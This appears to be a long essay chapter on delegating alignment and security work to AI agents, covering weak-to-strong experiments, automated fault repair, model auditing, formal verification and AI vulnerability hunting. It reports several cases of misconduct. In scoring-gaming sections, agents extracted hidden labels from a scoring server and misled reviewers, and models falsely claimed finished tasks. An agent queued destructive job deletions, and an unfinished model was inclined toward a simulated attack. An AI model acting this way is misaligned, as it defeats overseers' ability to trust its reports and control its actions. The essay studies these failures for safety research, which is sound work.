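### The price of keeping people involved

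Both Christiano and lc expect people to be heavily involved only at first. A commenter on lc's post hopes that people will stay in the process but doubts they will, because companies are racing each other and AI will be much more effective than their researchers. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* makes a similar prediction for the whole economy. Companies run by AI could make decisions much faster than companies run by people, so there would be strong pressure to drop any approval step that slowed them down.

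Something like this is already happening with coding agents. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default in Claude Code for individual subscribers and smaller teams, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Business customers who use the check complete about 25% more code changes, though the check may not account for all of the difference, since keen users may adopt it first. Before the default changed, a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off.

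The person whom the classifier replaced caught only about one dangerous command in seven, so the change was not simply a loss of safety. Companies also have good commercial reasons to prevent ordinary accidents, because customers don't want to pay for an agent that causes them. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, and the classifier flagged the commands before they ran. But companies have a weaker commercial motive to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened and would mostly harm people outside the company.

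The change also alters what "human oversight" means. People write the rules and choose the task, while software judges the individual steps. In tests with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 7% of the attacks even after Anthropic had strengthened it. The attacks were harsher than normal use, but a supervisor of a possibly misaligned AI has to plan for harsh cases. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Almost any pivotal act would include such changes, so by Anthropic's own advice people should check those steps.

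Competition also limits outside oversight. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That is a real danger in a race, but removing the evidence means outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

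A rule requiring every developer to keep human checks would prevent any of them from gaining an advantage by dropping the checks first. The speaker in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* expects such rules to spread too far, and points to the New York subway, where trains still carry conductors because their union lobbied for it. Limiting the rule to a short list of consequential actions would avoid most of this problem, though regulators would then face lobbying over each item.

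## Tests of AI systems doing safety research under supervision

A supervisor who can't tell good research from bad can stop an AI but can't safely use what it produces. Yudkowsky argues in point 30 of *AGI Ruin* that people will be in this position with every pivotal act. If they can't carry out the act today, the AI's plan must rely on facts about the world that they don't know, so they can't work out everything the plan would do. An AI whose plan they could fully understand in advance would be much weaker than they are in that field. They couldn't be sure of foreseeing all the effects of a plan even if it came from a person of their own intelligence who was trying to fool them. He concludes that no AI output could both save the world and be safe to use after people had checked it.

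In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano replies that checking research is far easier than producing it. This is true of some results but not others. Suppose an AI proposes a new way to train a small model to pick the better of two answers. Researchers train the model and test it on a thousand pairs of answers that experts have already judged, with verdicts the AI has never seen. They then compare the number of correct choices with the old method's. They don't have to understand why the new method works or trust the AI, and if the method is bad, they lose only an afternoon.

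Suppose the AI reports that its successor is safe to release, which is the estimate that Bowkis and colleagues fear people will get wrong. Researchers have no known correct answer to check this report against, and they can't put the new AI in a position to do serious harm and count how often it does. They have to measure something related, such as its honesty in a test, and judge how well that predicts what it would do with a real opportunity. If they judge wrongly, they may find out only after release.

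Elsewhere in his list, Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century, who couldn't tell from it why the air comes out cold. That person could switch the machine on and feel the cold air, but they couldn't learn that way whether the fluid in the pipes was poisonous. Christiano's rule works well when people only need to know that a result does what they wanted. With a pivotal plan, they would also need to know that it does nothing terrible, which is much harder to test.

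### Training a strong model with a weaker one

If AI becomes smarter than humans, humans will have to train it with examples and ratings that contain their own mistakes, and they would want it to learn what they meant rather than copy the mistakes. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents worked on a small version of this problem.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small language model to represent human supervisors and a larger one to represent a more capable AI. The small model, with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), learned from correct answers to pick the better of two chatbot replies. It then labelled new pairs, with many mistakes. The larger model, with four billion parameters, was then trained on those labels to do the same task.

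The researchers scored each training method by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. Let *w* be the weak teacher's accuracy on the test, *c* the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels, and *s* its accuracy when it trains on the teacher's labels using the method. Then

PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on the correct answers. Suppose, for example, that the teacher gets 60% of the test right and the student could get 80% with that training. A method that brings the student to 70% recovers half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

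Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better methods. Each had an isolated workspace, code for training and running models, working versions of earlier methods, storage for its own code, and a forum for sharing findings with the other eight. A server returned a PGR for any predictions an agent submitted, and Wen and colleagues kept the correct labels out of the workspaces. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the experiment, says one direction was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to change how much weight each training example received. The agents then came up with their own ideas, ran the experiments and decided what to try next.

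People chose the problem, built the test sets and tried to remove shortcuts from them. For example, they balanced right and wrong answers at every level of difficulty in a set of coding questions, so that nobody could score well just by marking the answers to hard questions as wrong.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. With the invented figures above, a PGR of 0.23 would put the student at 64.6% and a PGR of 0.97 would put it at 79.4%, where the target is 80%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

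The comparison somewhat favors the agents. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. They were tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The vague directions from people also helped the agents a lot. Agents without them soon settled on similar ideas and finished with a little under three times the human score, compared with more than four times for the directed team. But a detailed workflow made the agents perform worse, because they could no longer test an idea with a small experiment first and drop it if it failed.

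Wen and colleagues found most of the methods simple and intuitive. They call one of the exceptions "alien", although a few sentences are enough to explain it. When the teacher gives the same label to examples that the strong model represents similarly, those labels are probably right. The method ranks the examples by this and some related signs, discards the worse half and trains the student on the rest. It scored 0.75.

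The researchers understood and verified the agents' solutions in far less time than they would have needed to invent them, as Christiano would predict. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for the score, because training would then not favour ideas that people can follow.

### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also looked for ways to score well without solving the problem. On a set of mathematics questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On the coding questions, where the model was supposed to predict whether a program was right, one agent ran the programs against tests instead. Some agents trained the same method many times from different random starting points and kept the run that happened to score best.

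Agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction, resubmitting the whole set and checking whether the score went up or down. They did this for the five answers they were least sure of.

The researchers had predicted none of these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed as few as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries, and that they are a reason for people to inspect automated researchers' methods as well as their results.

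Even an honest agent could inflate the 0.97 score, because unlimited submissions would let it keep adjusting a method until it did well on that particular test. The scores on other kinds of data are therefore better evidence. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which is still twice the human baseline. A second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding, because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much weaker there.

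Wen and colleagues then tried a method at production scale, training Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems Anthropic uses for its products. The result improved by half a point, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect they failed to draw out Sonnet 4's existing ability to tell which replies were better, since they tried only one simple way of eliciting it. Anthropic's shorter account describes the method as the agents' most effective, but the full report describes it as one that had scored 0.78 in the small experiment.

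A single trial of one idea is weak evidence that such methods can't work on large models, but the result fits the rest of the experiment. The agents were very good at finding whatever worked for two small models on the data they were given, and the score did not reward them for finding methods that worked more broadly.

### Repairing known faults

In an August 2026 experiment, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce ten faults in small open models. These faults matter in real products and include deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents had up to 48 hours to work on each fault.

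Before each attempt, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method. Another AI model compared the paper with the code and rejected it if the two differed or if the method broke the rules. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers kept one more benchmark secret from the agents.

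The scoring made it hard to get a high score by exploiting a single test. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that the method closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* fractions and takes the *n*th root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is zero.

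The top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten faults on the secret benchmark, and the selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for at least a year and had published on at least one of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic, agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and people closed 20%.

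Chen and colleagues don't treat the human and agent scores as directly comparable, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so part of it is luck. More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use and a researcher costs $150, so people's time is probably better spent on the benchmarks than on suggesting methods.

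The agents cheated less than in the earlier experiment, or at least the monitors caught them less often. Out of 1,601 methods, 39 involved confirmed cheating. Most of these agents had re-run the same model hoping to get a better score by luck, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer about what they were doing. None of the 39 were among the reported methods. However, the monitors were Claude models, and these agents weren't trying very hard to hide.

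The agents weren't allowed to damage the model's other abilities, but the check for such damage was coarse. The model's score for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. These methods still passed because the check couldn't reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to what Carlsmith has in mind, in which an AI helps align a slightly more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions and raised the model's score in automated audits to 65%, using only about 2,400 examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, scores 72%.

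That result is impressive for so little data, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was improving the same audit score that the researchers reported. Automated audits can also miss serious problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an unfinished model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect the model's severe misalignment.

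Another version of the August paper has a more careful and accurate title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). An agent needs a benchmark to improve against, so it can't work on a fault that is new or was too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Some faults may also appear only after an agent has worked for days, and a researcher can't test hundreds of fixes for those in 30 minutes each.

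### Finding out what a model has learned

A developer also needs to find faults that nobody has described. One approach is to look inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the model's internal activity into a large number of "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten AI agents could use such a tool.

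Each agent had to find the feature that best matched a given concept, such as Portuguese text, among 131,072 features in one layer of a Google model. It wrote sentences, saw which features responded and narrowed down the candidates. A careful agent would include English sentences about Portuguese, to rule out features that respond to the topic rather than the language. Tan and colleagues then amplified the chosen feature to see whether the model began to write in Portuguese.

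The best agent's features scored 92.91 out of 100 at telling the concept apart from lookalikes, close to the 98.92 for features human experts picked. When the researchers turned the features up, the best agent's scored only 31.47, against 57.75 for the experts'. The agents often misread their own measurements. They could find features that accompany a concept, but were much worse at finding features that make the model act on it. Removing a model's tendency to deceive requires finding a feature that causes the deception.

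Auditing a model for hidden behaviour is harder to score, because usually nobody knows what there is to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) solved this by planting the behaviour themselves. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden tendencies, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and trained the models not to admit it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden tendency. The researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

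With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. Its best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool had another model write many fragments of text, which the model under investigation then continued outside its role as an assistant. Tools that examined the model's internals helped less, and an attempt to make it more honest by altering its internals cut the success rate to 22.3%. Sometimes a tool found the right clue, but the agent didn't recognise it among the irrelevant results. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, also concludes that current tools of this kind don't clearly help agents.

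When an audit finds a problem, people can easily check it. If the auditing agent reports that a model favours a particular country, they can ask the model a hundred questions about that country. An audit that finds nothing is much less informative. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 models hide a dangerous tendency, and that the agent catches 58% of them and never raises a false alarm. It finds 116, so 84 of the 884 models that pass are dangerous. Passing the audit only reduces the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 9.5%. Repeating the audit would reduce it further, but not by much if the agent keeps missing the same tendencies for the same reasons.

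### Research without an answer key

All these experiments were scored against a standard that somebody had to supply. Agents doing interpretability research usually have no such standard. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) explains that their findings are open-ended, vary between runs and often have no established correct answer to compare with. The agents' explanations seemed to agree with those of human experts, but closer examination showed that this agreement hid deeper problems with the evaluation. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a broader evaluation of agents doing AI research, concludes that they work "more like engineering optimizers than fully autonomous researchers."

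Commenters on lc's reappraisal of *AGI Ruin* argued about how much this matters. One wrote that nobody knows how to make an AI good at alignment research, and that models are bad at conceptual work of any kind. lc answered that companies can train models on parts of the job, such as interpretability, predicting another model's behavior, and catching models that earn a reward without doing the task. The commenter replied that models are much worse at these than at software engineering.

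Another commenter claimed that agents have produced stronger published results in safety research than in capability research, citing Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment as an example. This contradicts Lermen, who expects automation to favour capabilities. The commenter argued that many safety experiments need little computing power, so agents can make more attempts for the same money. One reply was that such experiments aren't central examples of the work needed to align a superintelligence.

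That answer is hard to dismiss, because a high PGR for a four-billion-parameter model doesn't show what goals a superintelligence would have. The commenter's best reply is that good weak-to-strong methods could train an AI to do work that people can't grade well. Anthropic chose the problem partly for this reason. But a method would have to carry over from gradable tasks to very different ones, and the agents' best method scored only half as high on coding as on chat.

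It is unclear how long this difficulty will last. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify and is improving quickly at them too, although conceptual reasoning may be among the slower to improve.

A steady two-year lag can still mean a widening gap. If two abilities double every year and one is two years behind, the lagging one will always be at a quarter of the other's level, and the gap between them will double every year.

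For alignment, even a two-year lag could be very bad, because AI could speed up capability research well before it can judge whether the resulting models are safe. Todd points out that finding more efficient learning algorithms is probably a verifiable task, and AI might manage it in as little as a year. This might well make models better at conceptual work, but people would then have to assess a much more capable AI before they had any experience with its judgement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed at which AI transforms society to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by progress in capabilities. People and organisations also need time to learn when to trust an AI's judgement, and a company in a race may not wait for that.

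Models also become less honest about their work when it is too hard for them. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. A programmer can catch this by running the code, but a researcher has no equivalent check for a long argument about the motives of a future AI, which can look finished even when it is bad.

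### Which work people can hand over

On this evidence, people can now delegate the search for ways to fix a known fault to AI agents, provided they have tested the benchmarks carefully, keep at least one secret, measure side effects more precisely than Chen and colleagues did, and examine how the winning method works. They can also use agents to look for unknown faults, because they can confirm whatever the agents find. But they shouldn't treat a report of no faults as permission to release a model.

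Agents can also take over some of the checking. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built agents that review interpretability papers by examining the code and data as well as the text. The agents agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. If an agent re-runs an experiment and gets a different number, a person can easily confirm it, but re-running an experiment can't settle whether it was worth doing.

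People still have to decide what to measure, judge whether a result will hold for a more capable model, and combine the evidence into an estimate of whether that model is safe. They may do these tasks badly, but if they delegate them to an AI, they can't reliably tell whether it has done any better, and Yudkowsky's point 30 still applies almost fully. Anthropic expects evaluation to replace new ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. In the simple race model described earlier, the plan fails without a pause if people must do more than about 6% of the work themselves, and none of these experiments measures how much they must do.

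Bowkis and colleagues suggest one way to test how good agents are at such judgements. Researchers could give an agent the notes and records from the first part of a finished project it has never seen, then ask it to continue. The project's known outcome would give them something to check the agent's work against, though only for questions that people have managed to answer.

Repairs like the ones Chen and colleagues tested would be easy for a rival to copy. The training data for Sonnet 5's repair came to about 2,400 examples, which another company could add to its own model's training in an afternoon. That company would still have to judge whether its next model was safe, which it couldn't determine from a competitor's training data.

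## Securing software and infrastructure with outputs that can be checked

Deciding whether a new model is safe takes expert judgement, which may be wrong. Some AI outputs need much less judgement because a simple program can check them. Arbital describes an extreme case in a thought experiment about an AI that can only prove theorems. People choose the theorems in advance and write them in Zermelo-Fraenkel (ZF) set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics. The AI submits a proof, and a machine checks it and then discards it, so people learn only whether the theorem has a proof.

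This is an extremely safe way to use a misaligned AI. The AI can't use its proof to persuade anyone or pass on a hidden message, because nobody reads the proof. The worst it can do is withhold a proof it could have found.

Nobody knows how to save the world by learning that certain theorems are provable. Such knowledge would advance mathematics, but the next AI developer would face the same alignment problem. Alignment researchers seldom have an exact theorem they need confirmed, since most of their theoretical work is deciding what to prove. An AI that suggested theorems would help more, but researchers would have to read its suggestions, and a misaligned AI could use them to influence how its successors are designed.

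According to Arbital, MIRI would make such an oracle a high priority if someone thought of a clever enough use for it. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* proposes some uses, but its author expects only two or three to be practical with systems built before the singularity, the point at which AI progress outpaces people. A commenter objected that just stating some of the problems formally might take a strongly superhuman intelligence.

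### The Riemann hypothesis

Arbital's examples of achievements that aren't pivotal include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 working years to read it.

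The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They first had to establish that Alpöge had proved the right statement. Experts had already vetted a formal version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted it. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

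The communities ran these checks on an "inert export", a bare record of the proof's logical steps, so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker finished checking the whole proof in under 28 minutes. He used Claude Code to run the checks. Because an agent could misreport a result, this would be a weakness if his were the only report, but anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the checks.

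This is a good example of people safely using a result they couldn't produce themselves. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, but they can accept this proof without trusting Claude or even understanding the argument. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) notes that the proof still lacks a complete human explanation. The proof also supports Ngo's view that AI can be far ahead of people in one field without being able to overpower them. But it is little evidence about Claude's goals. Claude also writes software and advises the public, and nobody can check most of that work in the same way.

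Yudkowsky's view that such a proof wouldn't lead to a pivotal act has held up so far, since rival developers can read the theorem and continue their work unchanged.

### How formal verification works

Theorems can also be about computer programs, including those that run banks, power stations and AI companies. Formal verification means proving that a program meets a precise specification. For example, a program that should return the larger of two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, returns *a* if *a* ≥ *b* and *b* otherwise.

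The first step is to write the specification. Let *m* be the program's answer. Someone might require that, for every *a* and *b*,

*m* ≥ *a* and *m* ≥ *b*.

The second step is the proof, which here has two cases. If *a* ≥ *b*, the program returns *a*, which is at least as large as both *a* and *b*. Otherwise *b* is larger than *a*, and the program returns *b*, which is also at least as large as both. In the third step, a checker rejects the proof if any line doesn't follow from the rules of logic.

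The proof covers every possible input, which testing couldn't do even for a program this simple. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of 64-bit numbers, and a computer that tested a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years to test them all.

Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter how much nonsense an AI produces when writing a proof, because the checker will reject it and make the AI try again. Whoever wrote the proof, people need to trust only the checker, a small program that they can verify separately.

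They also need the right specification. The one above omits the requirement that *m* must equal *a* or *b*, so a program that returns |*a*| + |*b*| meets it too. Given 3 and 5, that program returns 8, which is at least as large as both numbers but is not the intended answer. A checker would still be right to accept a proof that the program meets its specification.

This mistake is easy to see in a specification one line long. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a subtler one, which an AI made while translating mathematics into Lean. The original claim was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, which is false because the answer is 45. The AI specified that *x* was a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

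A proof can also be about the wrong program. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a real data-storage system, and got essentially the textbook version of the method Etcd uses. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In another study Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of the graduate-level mathematical statements an agent wrote compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the originals. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial reason to stress how much expertise the job takes, but they draw these cases from other people's research.

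### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, formal verification took too much expert work to be practical for most software. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying the roughly 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, code that many other programs use.

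*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the project avoided writing new specifications. Many libraries already come with a fuzz harness, a small program that feeds the library random data to see if it crashes. The researchers compiled each library with its harness and added checks that turn memory errors into crashes. Software then generated the theorem that the resulting program never crashes, and Claude had to prove it. A typical proof was about 600,000 lines long, and people had to review almost none of it.

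When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the new version. It could have cheated by rewriting the program so that it did nothing and never crashed. To discourage this, the researchers penalised patches and logged and audited every one. The project found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach.

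The proofs cover 239 entry points to the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in single-threaded programs on RISC-V chips. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar proof for x86 chips, which are much more widely used and harder to model. Experts guided the AI models on that project.

Lim and colleagues think the harnesses are a more serious limitation, because each one typically uses its library in only one way. Their example is a small library that lets a program open, read and close a stream of data. The harness reads once. Suppose another program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then asks for 40 more. Only 24 bytes are left, but the library copies all 40, running 16 bytes past the end of the data. The project's method would correctly prove that the harness never crashes, but a program that reads twice could still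 trigger the bug.

The comparison with seL4 is less dramatic than it looks because Claude's proofs establish less. The seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input, while Claude's proofs show only that a library doesn't crash when a program uses it in one particular way. Lim and colleagues have written broader harnesses for 29 libraries, which try every permitted order of operations. The theorems for these harnesses are harder to prove, so the team has published them as a challenge.

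A program can run without any technical failure and still be insecure. For example, a bank's website might show customers each other's statements. Security researchers call this a logic bug, in which the software breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tested four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. But because the rules are implicit, somebody has to write them down before a checker can confirm that a program follows them.

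### More flaws than people can fix

Most of the security work AI does is finding flaws rather than proving that there are none. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports.

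Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Garrity counted 217 fixed flaws and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, the people who look after each project. Garrity adds in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings but only 15 new fixes since early September.

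These counts make the project look somewhat worse than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared them with Anthropic's own dashboard, which lists 629 flaws that maintainers patched after receiving a report, whereas the 217 are only those the ledger marks as fixed. Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft quietly repair in their own products. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, and Garrity is openly sceptical of the project.

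Anthropic's headline number needs as much care. The dashboard gives a total of 37,966 candidates, but Anthropic (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone has examined it. The number shrinks quickly at each later stage:

| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
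| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched after a report | 629 |

So maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. In late May, they had patched 97 of 1,596, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. If the two counts are comparable, maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month over the summer and autumn while receiving about 650 new reports a month. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. Some of the reports won't need a patch, so the real backlog is smaller.

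The obstacle at nearly every stage is a shortage of people. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company has manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and remains "bottlenecked on our human capacity". The company now offers to scan projects on request, and has sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who agreed to take them. This gets the reports out faster, but leaves the maintainers to check them.

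Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, found that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. The other nine were still waiting for a decision. Maintainers also can't rely on Claude's severity ratings to choose which reports to read first. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

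KIberblick runs a much smaller search and reports that developers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it sent them. It checks every finding and includes a demonstration that the recipient can reproduce. This takes the sender more work but makes the flaw easy to confirm. A small project can choose easier targets, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the approach seems sensible for any flaw that a test can demonstrate.

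Patches are harder to check than reports of flaws. If an AI reports that some input crashes a program, a maintainer can try the input. The same test shows whether a patch stops that crash, but the maintainer also has to find out whether the flaw can be triggered another way and whether the patch has broken anything else.

In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complex flaws. Both models had low success rates. They often closed only some of the routes to a flaw, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Sometimes they changed what the program did. The six cases were difficult, so the models may do better on ordinary flaws, and newer models may also do better, but Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that skilled engineers still need to supervise the work.

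AI has therefore solved only part of the labour shortage that seemed to make a weak pivotal act possible. It can read far more code than people can, but every flaw it finds adds work for the same few maintainers.

### The same skill in other hands

Attackers can search the same code. In its first update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that Mythos could also build a working attack from a flaw it had found. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the median time from a flaw's publication to a usable attack was 771 days in 2018 and has since fallen sharply. A patch can also show attackers where to look, so publishing one helps people who install it quickly but may endanger the rest.

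Defenders have a further disadvantage, because an attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose a system has *n* serious flaws and an attacker has an independent chance *p* of finding and using each one. The attacker gets in with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a system has 100 flaws and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of exploiting each one, the chance that at least one is exploited is over 99%. If the defenders fix 90 of them, the chance is still 40%. Much of the benefit comes from the last few repairs, so a proof that rules out a whole class of flaws is preferable where one is available.

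There is little sign so far that attackers are exploiting the flaws that Anthropic publishes. VulnCheck has tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose entries credit Anthropic, and found that attackers had used two of them. It can't count flaws that attackers find privately, and a much more capable AI may still be able to exploit flaws that nobody has exploited yet.

Anthropic restricts who can use its strongest models for this work. Drew Todd of SecureWorld reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October 2026 the company merged Glasswing with another access programme into a three-tier system. Restricted access gives defenders a head start, but it lasts only months if rival developers are only months behind. Maintainers would have to work through their backlogs much faster to make full use of it.

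The AI that searches for flaws might be misaligned. Maintainers can confirm each flaw it reports, but they can't tell whether it has withheld others to use later. It could also write a patch that fixes one flaw and introduces another. A patch to a popular library soon reaches a huge number of computers, so a hidden flaw would be a serious danger even if every patch looked small and routine.

Formal proofs are much safer in this respect. If an AI proves that no input can crash a library, it can't have concealed an input that does. It might still have hidden a logic bug that the theorem doesn't cover. People who suspect the AI should therefore write or review the specification themselves, let the AI write the proof, and spend their time checking whatever the proof leaves out.

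### Using up the openings

Christiano's suggestion that trustworthy AI could use up the "free energy" available to a hostile AI applies well to software. A hostile AI that escaped its developer could exploit flaws in existing software to get money, computers to run on and control over useful machines. Each flaw that people fix beforehand removes one of these opportunities. The defenders' AI doesn't need to be as capable as the hostile one if it has more time and the maintainers' cooperation.

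Securing software mainly raises *S*, the greatest capability at which a misaligned AI would not cause a catastrophe. An AI that could seize a power grid today might fail if the grid's software were secure. It also helps raise *U*, the capability that people can safely supervise, because supervisors depend on software to restrict what an AI can reach, record what it does and shut it down.

Improved code helps only if maintainers adopt it and users, such as hospitals, replace the old version. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes verifying small, widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines as a lower-risk but still resource-intensive option, and pairs it with concrete plans for adoption.

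### "Guaranteed Safe AI"

A more ambitious proposal, usually called "Guaranteed Safe AI", would extend proofs from software to the physical world. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a proof that the AI's actions will keep the modelled world within that specification. David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad, is the programme director for this work at ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research.

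Suppose an AI controls a power grid. Engineers would model how electricity flows through the lines and how demand can change, and specify that no line may overload. Before changing anything, the AI would have to prove that the change was safe under every condition in the model. The operators could check the proof without knowing the AI's goals, just as mathematicians can check a proof without knowing why Claude chose a particular step.

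ARIA's *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (2024) argues that testing alone won't be reliable enough, because a powerful AI may anticipate and exploit situations beyond human experience. It predicts that people will eventually be able to build auditable models of the physical and social conditions for human flourishing. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple acknowledges that there is no known technical solution yet for making powerful AI interact safely with the real world.

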